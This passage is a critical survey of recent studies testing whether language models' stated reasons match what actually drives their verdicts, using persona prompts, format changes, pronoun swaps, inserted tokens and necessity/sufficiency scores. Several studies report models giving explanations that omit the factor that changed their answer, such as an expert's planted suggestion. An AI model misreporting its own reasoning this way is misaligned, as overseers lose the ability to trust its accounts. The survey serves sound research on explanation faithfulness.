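In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues changed the instruction more drastically. They asked three models to classify 500 social media posts as hate speech, offensive language or normal, and to list the words that led to the label. Each prompt told the model to take the perspective of a person with a particular trait, such as being 65, Muslim, right-wing or somewhat lonely. The researchers ran each of the 21 personas three times. They divided the personas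 into seven groups and measured agreement within each group, for example between the left-wing, right-wing and centrist personas.

Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If two personas disagreed on 10% of the words, and random choices would have produced disagreement on 40%, alpha would be 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 0.75. Alpha is interpreted like Fleiss' kappa.

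The researchers also tried two less sensitive tasks, one with 500 commonsense questions and the other with 263 sentences from film reviews. Both tasks used 12 personas that combined age, gender and ethnicity.

| Model | Hate speech: labels | Hate speech: words | Commonsense: answers | Commonsense: words | Film reviews: labels | Film reviews: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.81–0.86 | 0.71–0.76 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
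| Mistral-Medium | 0.57–0.89 | 0.75–0.83 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52–0.66 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

On hate speech, GPT-OSS-120B's labels were more consistent across personas than the words it gave as reasons, as one would expect if reasons change more easily than verdicts. Qwen3-32B mostly showed the opposite pattern. Mistral-Medium resembled GPT-OSS-120B for most persona traits, but when the personas differed in politics, its agreement (alpha) was lower for labels (0.57) than for words (0.75).

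These pairs of numbers are not really comparable. The alphas for labels cover all 500 posts, while those for words cover only the 199 that human annotators called offensive or hateful. Such posts often contain an insult or slur that almost any persona would pick out. The models did worst on the other 301 posts, often flagging harmless ones as harmful, so disagreements about labels may have been concentrated there. That could explain Qwen3's reversal without any difference in how it treats reasons and verdicts.

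In the other two tasks, agreement was higher on the answer than on the words for all three models, as the margin argument predicts for confident verdicts. But a list of words can differ in many more ways than a single label, so some gap would be likely anyway.

Sampling noise may also account for part of the disagreement. The models ran at their default settings, which involve some randomness, and Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues do not report how often a persona listed the same words when rerun. They report that each alpha varied by no more than about 0.03 between runs, but overall agreement can stay steady while individual lists change.

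They also did not limit the comparison to posts where the label stayed the same. The label differed across political personas on 26% of posts for GPT-OSS, 50% for Mistral and 56% for Qwen3. Many of the differences in cited words must therefore come from posts that received different labels.

The persona prompt did more than reword the instruction, because it told the model to let the person's background guide its reasoning. If a left-wing persona and a right-wing one cite different words, both have followed the instruction. Agreement between personas is more informative. GPT-OSS and Mistral chose largely the same words across personas, even though the prompt explicitly asked them to take someone else's perspective on the post. This counts against the view that the wording of the instruction determines what a model cites.

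One transcript does support the surface account. The post was a remark about white South Africans looking corporate in their swimming costumes. As a right-wing persona, GPT-OSS leaned towards "normal", then noted that the output had to include a list of words. It considered several and chose "white". It is hard to see how that word is a reason for calling the post normal, and the model seems to have cited it only because the format required a list.

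### Cues that affect the explanation but not the verdict

*Persona Prompting* mixes changed and unchanged verdicts, but *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) separates them. It tested five small models as judges, showing them true, reversed or placebo labels alongside the material they were judging. For cases where the verdict was the same as without a label, it measured how far the language of the explanation conformed to the label.

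The share of conforming language was about 0.43 for Mistral-7B and 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B. It was about 0 to 0.10 for Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B. In the more susceptible models, placebo labels had about as much effect as the other labels.

A cue in the prompt can therefore change the rhetoric of an explanation without changing the verdict, though it barely did so in three of the five models. The measure doesn't capture which factors the explanation cites. A label also gives the judge new information, or what looks like information, whereas a rewording should add none.

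### The same case in another format

Changing the format of a case should not change the information in it. *Accept or Deny?* gives the example of a loan applicant whose age, sex, loan period and purpose can be written as a list, as an ordinary sentence or in JSON, a notation for labelled data. People would read all three as the same application.

Models can respond differently to the same data in a different format. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) tested seven models, some specialised for decisions about tables. When the researchers supplied table rows as JSON or in Markdown, a simple text markup, the models changed between 12 and 18% of their classifications. Because the decisions themselves changed, this result shows only that format can matter, not that it changes the reasons models give for an unchanged decision.

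In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recorded both verdicts and reasons. They tested four commercial services that let users upload documents, built on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Long. They took 250 cases from each of four datasets: medical exam questions, patient records, decisions about people that test for discrimination, and credit card clients. They saved each case in four formats, plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV (a table stored as comma-separated values), and kept the instruction the same throughout.

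Each service returned a decision and up to ten pieces of evidence from the file. A program then sorted the evidence into categories by keyword, so that "65-year-old male with fever and cough" became age, gender and symptom. This is close to coding cited factors. The researchers counted the evidence as having shifted if the overlap between two formats fell below 0.3, so the count picks up only large changes. The two loan rationales, with an overlap of 0.2, would count as a shift, but two lists of three factors that shared two of them would not.

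The evidence shifted in 25.1% of cases on average. The decision also changed in 63.6% of those cases and stayed the same in the other 36.4%. In about 9% of all cases, therefore, the evidence changed substantially but the decision did not.

The decision was the same in every format for about 59% of cases, and the evidence given for it changed in roughly 16% of those. Where the decision changed, the evidence changed in about 39% of cases. Reasons changed more often when the decision did, as they should if they have some connection to it, but they also changed in some cases where the decision stayed the same.

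The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks. In the dataset that tests for discrimination, the decision changed in 15% of cases and the evidence shifted in 36%. Even if the evidence shifted every time the decision changed, it also shifted without a change in decision in at least 21% of cases. For the Gemini service, that minimum is 41%. On credit card clients, by contrast, the Claude service changed its decision in 25% of cases, but its evidence never shifted. It may have cited the same few categories for every client, whatever it decided.

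These results are the closest available to a test of the modest claim, but the 25.1% figure for evidence includes whatever variation would occur between runs of the same file, so it does not measure excess change. Zhang and colleagues ran every file three times, but they used the repeats to check whether decisions were stable. The variation between runs could be large. Even at temperature 0, the least stable combination of service and format produced the same decision in all three runs for only 11% of cases.

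The file format can also change what the model reads. Each service converts an uploaded file before passing it to the model, and the conversion may lose or scramble some of the content. On medical exam questions, the GPT-4o service was 52 percentage points less accurate with CSV files than with plain text. A slightly unfamiliar layout alone is unlikely to cause such a large drop. The model probably did not receive the question in a usable form, which could also explain why it cited different evidence.

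Markdown is a fairer comparison because it is mostly plain text with a few extra symbols. It changed only 1.9% of the same service's answers and shifted the mix of evidence categories by 0.10, compared with 0.52 for CSV, on a scale where 0 means no difference. On patient records, however, Markdown shifted the Claude service's evidence mix by 0.63, three times as far as CSV did. Accuracy fell by only 3 points, so a failure to read the file seems a less likely explanation here.

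Even if format does affect the evidence a model cites, that would not settle whether the surface account is right or the decision process changed. The format may alter what the model computes in reaching its verdict. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) investigates this possibility by examining the internals of models that grade text. Zhang and colleagues call unchanged decisions with shifted evidence "silent violations" and take them to mean that the basis of the decision has changed, but their data show only that the cited evidence changed.

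A simpler experiment would keep the format and change only the order of the fields, for example by putting the loan applicant's savings before their income, and then code which factors the model cites. No one seems to have run it, although it would need few resources and would avoid the problem of files that a service cannot read.

### Five ways to ask a model what would change its answer

If wording affects what models report about their decisions, better wording might make the reports more accurate. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested this with models that take both images and text. They withheld part of the evidence, for example by giving a model a film's plot summary without its poster. The model named the film's genres and then predicted which genres it would name if it also had the poster. The researchers then supplied the poster and compared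 the prediction with the genres the model named.

Models greatly underestimated the effect of the missing evidence. Across ten models, the median predicted rate of change for films was 9.6%, while the median actual rate was 70.1%. Strict scoring, which counted any added or dropped genre as a change, explains little of this gap, because a more lenient rule still gave 62.9%.

The prompt itself might have been responsible, because it instructed the model to repeat its genres if the poster would not change them and called this the expected answer whenever the poster would add nothing. The researchers therefore tried four other wordings with two of the models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The table gives the median percentage of changed answers for films and for questions about driving scenes, where the model saw only three of six camera views.

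| Wording of the request | Films | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| Sentence about repeating the answer removed | 32.0 | 6.7 |
| Neutral rewording in a new order | 20.9 | 14.8 |
| Both outcomes described as equally expected | 17.6 | 13.0 |
| "Insufficient" listed before "sufficient" | 9.7 | 5.7 |
| Actual change | 68.8 | 25.7 |

Deleting one sentence from the instruction tripled the predicted rate for films. The instruction clearly affected a self-report, and random sampling is an unlikely cause because the models always output their most probable token. However, the deleted sentence was a strong hint, so removing it changed more than the phrasing. Reversing the order of the two options had almost no effect.

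None of the four new wordings closed the gap between the predicted and actual rates of change. The 64 comparisons covered every combination of two models, four tasks, two kinds of missing evidence and the four wordings. The actual rate exceeded the predicted rate in 52 of them, equalled it in 8 and fell below it in 4, by at most 6.9 percentage points. But half of the comparisons come from mathematical tasks in which the picture and the text carry the same information. The predictions for those tasks stayed at or near zero whatever the wording, so the count of 52 overstates how thoroughly the result was tested.

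Still, a tendency that persists across five wordings is unlikely to come from the wording alone. It may not reflect the decision process either. A model might tend to treat whatever evidence it has as enough, which would make its reports consistent across wordings but wrong.

Javadov and colleagues measured actual change only once, using the answers the models gave under the standard wording. But rewording the request for a report can also change the answer. In the main experiment, adding that request to a prompt that had asked only for genres changed the answer for about 60% of films. A report given under a new wording may therefore be about a different answer from the one the researchers graded it against. To find out whether any wording produces more accurate reports, they would have to measure the models' behaviour again under each wording.

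## Experiments that paraphrase or alter the text of the case

Rewording the case is riskier than rewording the instruction because it can change the facts of the case. If a paraphrase of a loan application leaves out the late payments, the model should give different reasons. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by altering only details that should not matter, such as a patient's pronouns, or by adding material that a careful reader would ignore, but in several of these experiments the facts seem to have changed anyway.

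### Changing a patient's pronouns

*MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4.1 reasons differently about a patient described as "he", "she" or "they". Physicians marked the clinically decisive phrases in 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, such as "prolonged labor" in a case about a newborn with an injured collarbone. Software then produced two more versions of each question, one with the patient's gender swapped and one with they/them pronouns. The researchers also made copies of every version, each with one decisive phrase deleted, which brought each version to about 23,000 items. In the transcripts printed in the paper, GPT-4.1 gives its reasoning before its answer.

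To compare two pieces of reasoning, they converted each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The score is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. It averaged between 0.844 and 0.856, depending on the pair of versions compared, and the 5th percentile was about 0.73.

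These scores are hard to interpret. Text similarity is a poor guide to whether two rationales cite the same factors, and *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this kind of measure can score contradictory claims as similar. The study also didn't compare repeated runs of the same version, so 0.85 may be no lower than those runs would score. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), a study of how models moderate slurs, did compare repeated runs and found that their rationales scored above 0.95. But it used a different similarity measure on a different task, so the gap between 0.95 and 0.85 means little.

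Reading the rationales provides the more useful evidence. For each comparison between versions, Ghosh and colleagues took 200 pairs of rationales that scored close to the 5th percentile and labelled by hand how the two in each pair differed.

| Kind of divergence | What changes | Pairs out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor shift | Which symptom or condition the model treats as decisive | 162–167 |
| Differential reordering | The order or priority of the steps in the reasoning | 160–166 |
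| Management rationale | Whether the reasoning includes a particular test or treatment step | 38–48 |
| Tonal shift | How assertive the reasoning sounds | 5–12 |

A factor shift is close to what a test of the modest claim would count as a change in cited factors. The counts add up to far more than 200, so many pairs must have received more than one label. Ghosh and colleagues also report that about 80% of the pairs showed at least one of two changes, a factor shift or a reordering. Roughly the same share showed each change, so the labellers must have applied both labels to nearly the same pairs. The two changes may usually occur together, or the labellers may have had trouble telling them apart.

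Factor shifts were common among these pairs because the researchers chose pairs with unusually dissimilar reasoning. If the pairs below the 5th percentile resemble those near it, such shifts affect at least 4% of all comparisons (80% of the lowest 5%). Their frequency in the other 95% is unknown.

The paper says these divergences occur even when the diagnosis stays the same, but neither its main text nor its appendix reports how many of the divergent pairs had the same diagnosis. The appendix gives one example of each of the four kinds, and the answers differ in three of them.

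The example of a factor shift concerns a 70-year-old former shipyard worker who is short of breath and had radiation treatment to the chest seven years earlier. The question asks for the greatest risk factor for the patient's condition. With the original pronouns, GPT-4.1 emphasized asbestos exposure and answered "occupational exposure". With they/them pronouns, it emphasized the radiation and answered "radiation therapy". The example cannot show that reasons change while the decision stays the same, because the factor the model chooses is also its answer.

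The pronouns may not have caused the different answers. The first rationale relies on calcified plaques in the X-ray, a classic sign of asbestos exposure. The second does not list them among the findings, and its case against asbestos is partly that asbestos often causes such plaques. The other two pairs with different answers follow the same pattern. In one pair, a rationale depends on an X-ray that is described as "not shown" in its counterpart. In the other pair, a rationale depends on a very low count of immature red blood cells, which its counterpart never mentions.

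Each pair of texts should have contained the same findings. GPT-4.1 may have overlooked some of them, but the remark about the missing X-ray suggests that at least one text lacked a finding that the other included, either because the rewriting dropped it or because the researchers compared the text with the wrong copy. If that happened often, many of the factor shifts would be sensible responses to different facts.

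The answer stayed the same only in the fourth example, a tonal shift. Both rationales cite a sore throat, fever, pus on the tonsils and tender lymph nodes as evidence of a streptococcal throat infection. One also cites a swollen throat lining, so the factor overlap is 4/5 = 0.8.

Even a swap that changes only the patient's gender can change the medical meaning of a case. Ghosh and colleagues list hirsutism (male-pattern hair growth in women) and a history of breast cancer among the conditions that typically produced factor shifts. A doctor should interpret both differently in a man than in a woman.

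Demographic details can change the answer as well as the reasons, so the missing count of unchanged diagnoses matters. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 medical questions, adding a patient's race and sex at the start of each. The answer differed from the one given without this description in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. Some of the descriptions clashed with the case, for example by introducing a 45-year-old before a question about a newborn.

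Purkayastha and colleagues scored changes in the explanations separately from changes in the answers. In one printed case, about the statistics of a lymphoma study, MedGemma 27B gave the same answer with all six descriptions and with none. Its explanations still scored 0.22 for divergence, above the model's average of 0.17. In the printed excerpts, though, the model gave the same reason, that the effect of treatment depended on patients' immune cell counts. So a divergence score can be fairly high even when the main cited factor has not changed.

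### Explaining a decision that the prompt supplies

An experiment can keep a decision fixed by stating it in the prompt. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) wrote 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each gave the outcome, such as a rejected loan, and the model only had to explain it. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in a cue to the person's gender, race, age or religion, often a name. Across five models, the number of distinct reasons differed between the two explanations by an average of 3.74, with a median of 2.

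The name's effect may be smaller than it sounds, because a program estimated the number of reasons by grouping similar sentences, and a long-winded explanation could appear to contain more reasons than it does. The measure also ignores what the reasons are, so two explanations with three entirely different reasons each would show no difference.

The statistical test is no more informative. Veldanda took the absolute difference between the two explanations and tested whether it was typically greater than zero. An absolute difference cannot be negative, so random variation alone would also pass the test. The extremely small p-values therefore show that the explanations differed but do not show that the names caused the difference.

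A more basic limit of the design as a test of the surface account is that the model never decided anything, so there was no decision process for its explanation to describe. Veldanda also had the models justify the opposite decision in the same scenario, and they nearly always produced an explanation. Models can evidently supply reasons for a decision they did not make. This result does not show whether they do the same when they explain their own verdicts.

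### Fixing the answer and disturbing the question

In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models give their own answer before explaining it (predict-then-explain). Their method, MATCHA, inserts stray tokens into the question, lengthening it by about a fifth. The tokens are chosen to disrupt the reasoning without changing the answer. An attempt succeeds if the model still answers correctly but a second model judges its reasoning to be wrong.

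The experiment tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on one-step arithmetic, multi-step arithmetic and commonsense questions. The table averages results across the three sets and includes only questions the model answered correctly before the insertions. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | Answer and reasoning correct (%) | Answer correct, reasoning wrong (%) | Answer wrong (%) | Share of correct answers with wrong reasoning (%) |
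|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 56.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0 | 11.9 | 42.1 | 21 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.6 | 11.3 | 50.1 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.1 | 3.7 | 42.2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 42.2 | 11.1 | 46.7 | 21 |

The answers were not very robust, although the paper's title suggests they were. In every model, the insertions led to a wrong answer at least twice as often as they led to a correct answer with flawed reasoning. In four of the models, the judge found flawed reasoning in about a fifth of the answers that stayed correct.

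In one problem, Joan, Sally and Jessica had 9, 5 and 2 balloons, and DeepSeek-R1-7B correctly gave the total as 16. The altered question contained the meaningless string "amps-bal", which the model's reasoning treated as a fourth person with 2 balloons. The reasoning reached a total of 18, then identified a mismatch with the answer the model had already given.

This is a real mismatch between an answer and its explanation, but the insertion was hardly a neutral rewording. Other insertions damaged the numbers. One split the "48" in a problem about doughnuts into a 4 and an 8, and the model then used 4 in its reasoning. In a random sample of altered questions, human annotators found the meaning largely intact in 88 to 98%, depending on the set, but damaged questions may be more common among the successful attempts.

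Inserting random tokens produced much of the same effect as inserting carefully chosen ones. When Jiang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on the multi-step problems, random insertions produced wrong reasoning with a correct answer in 10.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for the full method.

Some of that 10% would probably remain without the insertions. The models had to answer the multi-step problems before working them out, and they got only 10 to 25% right. A model that guesses the total correctly may well make a mistake when it later tries to derive it. Jiang and colleagues give no matching figure for the unaltered questions, so readers can't subtract it from the 10%.

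The judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, is another weak point. It agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time, so its error rate of about 20% is larger than the reported results of 4 to 14%. Llama-3-8B kept its correct answer in 69.8% of cases. If its reasoning had been sound in all of them and the judge had wrongly faulted a fifth, the result would have been 14.0%, close to the 13.7% reported. The judge cannot have wrongly faulted a fifth of every model's correct answers, since it faulted only 6% of Qwen2.5-7B's, but its mistakes could still account for much of the effect.

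It also assessed whether the model's reasoning was correct, not which factors the model cited. An arithmetic error counts as wrong reasoning even if the model used all the right facts, and sound reasoning from different facts could pass.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment in which they kept the question's wording the same but slightly altered the numbers that represent it inside the model. The average rate of wrong reasoning with a correct answer was 5.8 to 15.2%, similar to the rate with inserted tokens. The models' explanations were therefore fragile even when the wording did not change, whereas the fragility should be specific to wording if the surface account explained it.

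The results may not hold for current models. The five models tested are small and date from 2023 to early 2025, and the judge is older than most of them. Some of the altered questions also misled GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, but the commonsense ones were much less effective on GPT-4o, the stronger of the two.

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) provides some evidence that asking for the answer first makes little difference to the reasons a model gives. Models explained how persuasive an image was, either with the correct label supplied or after choosing a label themselves. When they chose the correct label, the two rationales were about 92% similar in meaning. But this again measures text similarity, so the cited factors could have differed more than the figure suggests.

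### Irrelevant details and emotional appeals

Researchers can also alter a case by adding irrelevant facts. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, asked four models to score each of 50 fictional psychiatric patients on their risk of needing to go to hospital. Each profile began with 15 relevant features. They then added up to 50 irrelevant ones, such as eye colour and whether the patient liked chocolate, five at a time. They used four versions of the instruction and ran every combination five times, for 44,000 runs in total.

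Instability here means the absolute difference between a patient's average score with the added details and without them. It grew significantly in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and instruction as more details were added. The increase was significant with all four instructions for GPT-4o mini but with only one for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The largest jump came with the first five details, which Panda and colleagues take to mean that models are most sensitive when irrelevant information first appears. Sampling noise could produce the same jump. With no added details, the measure compares a score with itself, so it is zero by definition. Once details are added, it compares two separate sets of runs, and any randomness makes it positive even if the model ignores the details. A second set of runs on the original profiles would have shown how much of the jump was noise.

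These results all concern the scores rather than the reasons. The models' output did include a weight and an explanation for each feature, but Panda and colleagues report only examples. In one, having a driving licence added 0.5 to the risk, with the explanation that it could be a barrier to getting care or staying independent, although a licence usually suggests nearly the opposite. Being bilingual subtracted 0.5, and donating blood subtracted 0.2. The size and even the direction of such weights varied between patients.

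At least one of the instructions pushed the models to put a number on every feature, so a model could hardly avoid giving a reason for coffee or blood donation. These examples are therefore weaker evidence that the models improvised their explanations. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether the stated weights matched the features' actual effect on the scores.

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, added emotional appeals to cases with explicit rules. In one case, a mortgage applicant had a credit score of 672 when the rules required at least 680. Some versions of each case included a plea describing anxiety and desperation, and others had a neutral passage of similar length. In the main experiment, they told the models to ignore inadmissible material.

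Across six models and 12,113 responses, the approval rate differed by only 0.1 percentage points between the emotional and neutral versions. Decisions differed in 6.3% of pairs, but these differences nearly cancelled out, as the emotional version turned 373 refusals into approvals and 386 approvals into refusals. Changing the evidence usually changed the decision as it should, so the models were not just repeating one answer.

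Each response also named the rules behind the decision and gave a short explanation. Chun and Elkins searched the explanations for 847 emotional terms and found none, and they report no inconsistencies in the use of the rules. They did not compare the rules a model cited with and without the appeal, so an appeal could have changed which rules the model cited without adding emotional language to its explanation.

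The cases also limited how much the reasons could vary. The applicant with a score of 672 broke only the rule on scores, and the other applicant whom the models should refuse broke only the limit on debt. Each refusal therefore had only one adequate ground, which an accurate rationale has to cite every time. An applicant who broke three rules at once would make a better test.

Both studies collected much of the data needed to test the modest claim directly. Panda and colleagues have numerical weights for named features from repeated runs. Chun and Elkins have rule numbers, which need no coding, from 20 runs of each prompt. Reanalysing the saved responses would be much cheaper than running a new experiment.

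### The same evidence for a different diagnosis

Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, describe verdicts that change while the reasons stay the same, whereas the concern in all the patterns so far is that reasons might change while the verdict stays the same. They gave four models brain scans from 90 patients, half with glioblastoma, a tumour that starts in the brain, and half with a metastasis, a tumour that has spread there from elsewhere. A scan typically consisted of about 20 images, each a slice through the brain. The models had to name the tumour or answer "unsure", list the images in which it was visible and say which side of the brain it was on.

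The researchers changed the order of the images and the wording of the instruction. The simplest wording change only swapped the order of the two diagnoses. They scored the lists of images by their overlap with lists made by experts, using the same formula as for cited factors. The table shows the effect of the swap on two kinds of scan, T1 (taken with a contrast agent) and T2.

| Model and scan | Diagnosis changed (%) | Overlap with experts before | Overlap with experts after | Side of tumour changed (%) |
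|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, T1 | 6.7 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, T2 | 11.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4, T1 | 5.6 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4, T2 | 11.1 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, T1 | 14.4 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, T2 | 16.7 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 8.8 |
| MedGemma-27B, T1 | 59.1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 35.7 |
| MedGemma-27B, T2 | 67.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 34.1 |

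MedGemma, a model trained specifically for medicine, gave different diagnoses in most cases, but its average overlap with the experts barely changed. The other changes to the prompt had a similar effect. For example, reversing the images changed 48.9% of MedGemma's diagnoses on T2 scans but lowered its overlap only from 0.57 to 0.52.

Khoramfar and colleagues conclude that the reported evidence was stable, but an average overlap with the experts cannot show this. If the experts marked images 5 to 10, a model that lists images 5 to 7 under one wording and 8 to 10 under the other has an overlap of 0.5 with the experts both times, even though its two lists share no images. Comparing each model's lists across wordings would show whether its reported evidence was stable.

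The side of the tumour, which the models reported as part of their evidence, was less stable. After the wording swap, MedGemma changed the reported side in about a third of cases, usually to undetermined or to the opposite side. GPT-5.4 changed the reported side more often than the diagnosis.

It is also debatable whether these reports count as reasons, because the prompt asked the model where the tumour was, not why it chose one diagnosis over the other. A tumour appears in the same images whichever kind it is, so a model can consistently locate it and still give different diagnoses. A better test would ask which features of the tumour the diagnosis was based on.

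When the researchers removed every image that showed the tumour or the swelling around it, MedGemma still named a tumour type for 76.1% of T1 scans, and Gemini for 58.9%. GPT-5.4 did so for only 26.7% of T1 scans and 10.0% of T2 scans. A model that points to the right images may therefore not have relied on them.

The earlier margin argument can explain both patterns. For a hopeless loan application, the model's closest choice is which failing to mention first. For a brain scan, it is more likely to be the diagnosis, because the two tumours are hard to tell apart and the models were right in only 46 to 80% of cases. If so, whether reasons or verdicts are less stable depends on the kind of case researchers choose.

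People also show both patterns. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), annotators judged statements against a written description and against a picture. One annotator found a contradiction both times but for different reasons. Another changed the label from "neutral" to "contradiction", although both explanations were about whether the scene was in Colorado. This second pattern, the same reason for a different label, appeared in only 14 of 850 pairs of explanations. The comparison with models is loose, because the picture and the description gave the annotators different information.

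Rationales that give different reasons for the same verdict can all be faithful if the case offers several adequate grounds. But if a model gives exactly the same reasons for opposite verdicts on the same case, those reasons cannot explain why it chose one verdict over the other. The rationale omits whatever made the difference, such as the order of the labels.

The surface account does not explain the reverse pattern well. If wording determined the reasons, swapping two labels should have changed the reported evidence at least as readily as the diagnosis, but the lists of images hardly changed on average. Unchanged reasons may still be unfaithful, though, since a model could describe the obvious features of a case in the same way whatever had influenced its verdict. Telling these possibilities apart requires measuring what influenced each verdict, for example by computing how much each part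 of the input contributed before and after a paraphrase.

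## Tests of whether the cited factors drove the verdict

When a model cites low income as a reason for refusing an application, the rationale implies that income affected the verdict. Researchers can test this by raising the income, leaving the rest of the application unchanged, and checking whether the model still refuses. They can also hide everything except the income and check whether that alone produces a refusal. Neither test requires access to the model's internals, and each measures how much income influenced the verdict, which researchers can compare with the rationale.

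### Necessity and sufficiency scores

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar and colleagues turn the two tests into scores. Let y be the model's original verdict on a case and M the verdict it returns on an altered case. The altered case x₋f changes only factor f, while x₊f keeps f and masks the other factors. Over n trials,

necessity(f) = (1/n) Σ 1[M(x₋f) ≠ y]

sufficiency(f) = (1/n) Σ 1[M(x₊f) = y]

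where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The necessity score is therefore the share of trials in which changing the factor changes the verdict, and the sufficiency score is the share in which the factor alone preserves it.

Suppose the lender raises the fictional applicant's income and runs the application three times, getting "deny", "approve" and "deny". Income's necessity score is 1/3. If the lender then masks everything except the original income and gets "deny" all three times, income's sufficiency score is 1. The two scores can differ because the applicant has other failings. When any one failing is enough for a refusal, each can have a sufficiency score of 1 and a necessity score of 0.

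Both scores need a baseline. A cautious model might refuse a blank application, which would give every factor a sufficiency score of 1, however little it mattered. And if a model changes its verdict in one rerun out of five, even an irrelevant factor such as the applicant's eye colour will have a necessity score of about 0.2.

### What models cite and what moves their verdicts

Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY applied the scores to two tasks. In the first, models matched each of 100 fictional clients with one of 13 financial advisors. Each client's description included 18 features, such as age and financial goals. In the second, models rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from eight categories, such as profanity or jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules).

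The models named the three factors that had most influenced each answer, in order of importance. The researchers then altered the factors and ran each altered case three times. They count GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort as four of their eight models. The others are Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Average across the eight | Advisor recommendation | Prompt monitoring |
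|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between cited order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation between cited order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Responses where an uncited factor beat the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Responses where an uncited factor beat the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A random order would give an average correlation of 0, so the order in which models cite factors carries some information, though not much in the advisor task. The correlations also differ widely between models. In prompt monitoring, the correlation with necessity was 0.711 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.014 for Haiku 4.5.

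The 57.6% figure sounds worse than it is. If no scores tied, a model that chose three of the 18 client features at random would pick the three strongest only once in 816 times. The test also compares the weakest of the three cited features with the strongest of the 15 uncited ones. Because each score rests on only three trials, an uncited feature may well outscore the weakest cited feature by chance.

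Comparing whole sets is more favourable to the models. The three cited features averaged a necessity score of 0.584, and the three highest-scoring uncited features averaged 0.561. The researchers picked the uncited three for their high scores, so a cited set that matches them is considerably better than an arbitrary one. In prompt monitoring, the models had little chance to omit an important factor, because no prompt had more than four risky passages.

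Some of the measured influence may be noise. Pawar and colleagues report no necessity score for rerunning an unaltered case, but one of their checks gives a rough idea of the noise. When they replaced a risky passage with another from the same category, such as one piece of profanity with another, the risk score changed in about 31% of trials with Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. In the main experiment, deleting the third-cited passage changed the score in only 22% of trials. The two figures cover different models and cases, and passages in the same category may differ in severity, but the comparison suggests that the third reason a model gives may have little influence that this method can detect.

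Models also seem to favour some reasons regardless of their effect. When a prompt contained a jailbreak attempt, they cited it more often than any other risk, even though harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on the scores. In the advisor task, by contrast, the features that models cited most often were generally the most influential (citation frequency had a rank correlation of 0.903 with necessity). That figure describes averages over many clients, so a model could achieve it by citing the features that usually matter, even when a particular client's case depended on something else.

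GPT-5.4 made better choices about which factors to cite when it reasoned more. In the advisor task, the share of responses that left out a factor with higher sufficiency than the weakest cited one fell from 76% with reasoning off to 40% at the highest setting. The order of the cited factors improved less steadily. Its correlation with necessity rose from 0.194 to 0.452 at medium effort, then fell to 0.353.

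The instruction probably helped the models. It told them to consider whether the outcome would change if a feature were different, and whether that feature alone would determine it. These are almost exactly the two criteria the researchers used for scoring. A model asked only to explain its choice might do worse.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a simpler test. Researchers insert a change into the prompt, and an explanation counts as faithful if it mentions the change when the decision changes and omits it when the decision stays the same. Small models can fail this kind of test badly. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was the answer. In three models with up to 8 billion parameters, the sentence raised the rate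 of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22%. Yet the explanations attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases in three of the four models tested, and in 6.4% of cases in the fourth.

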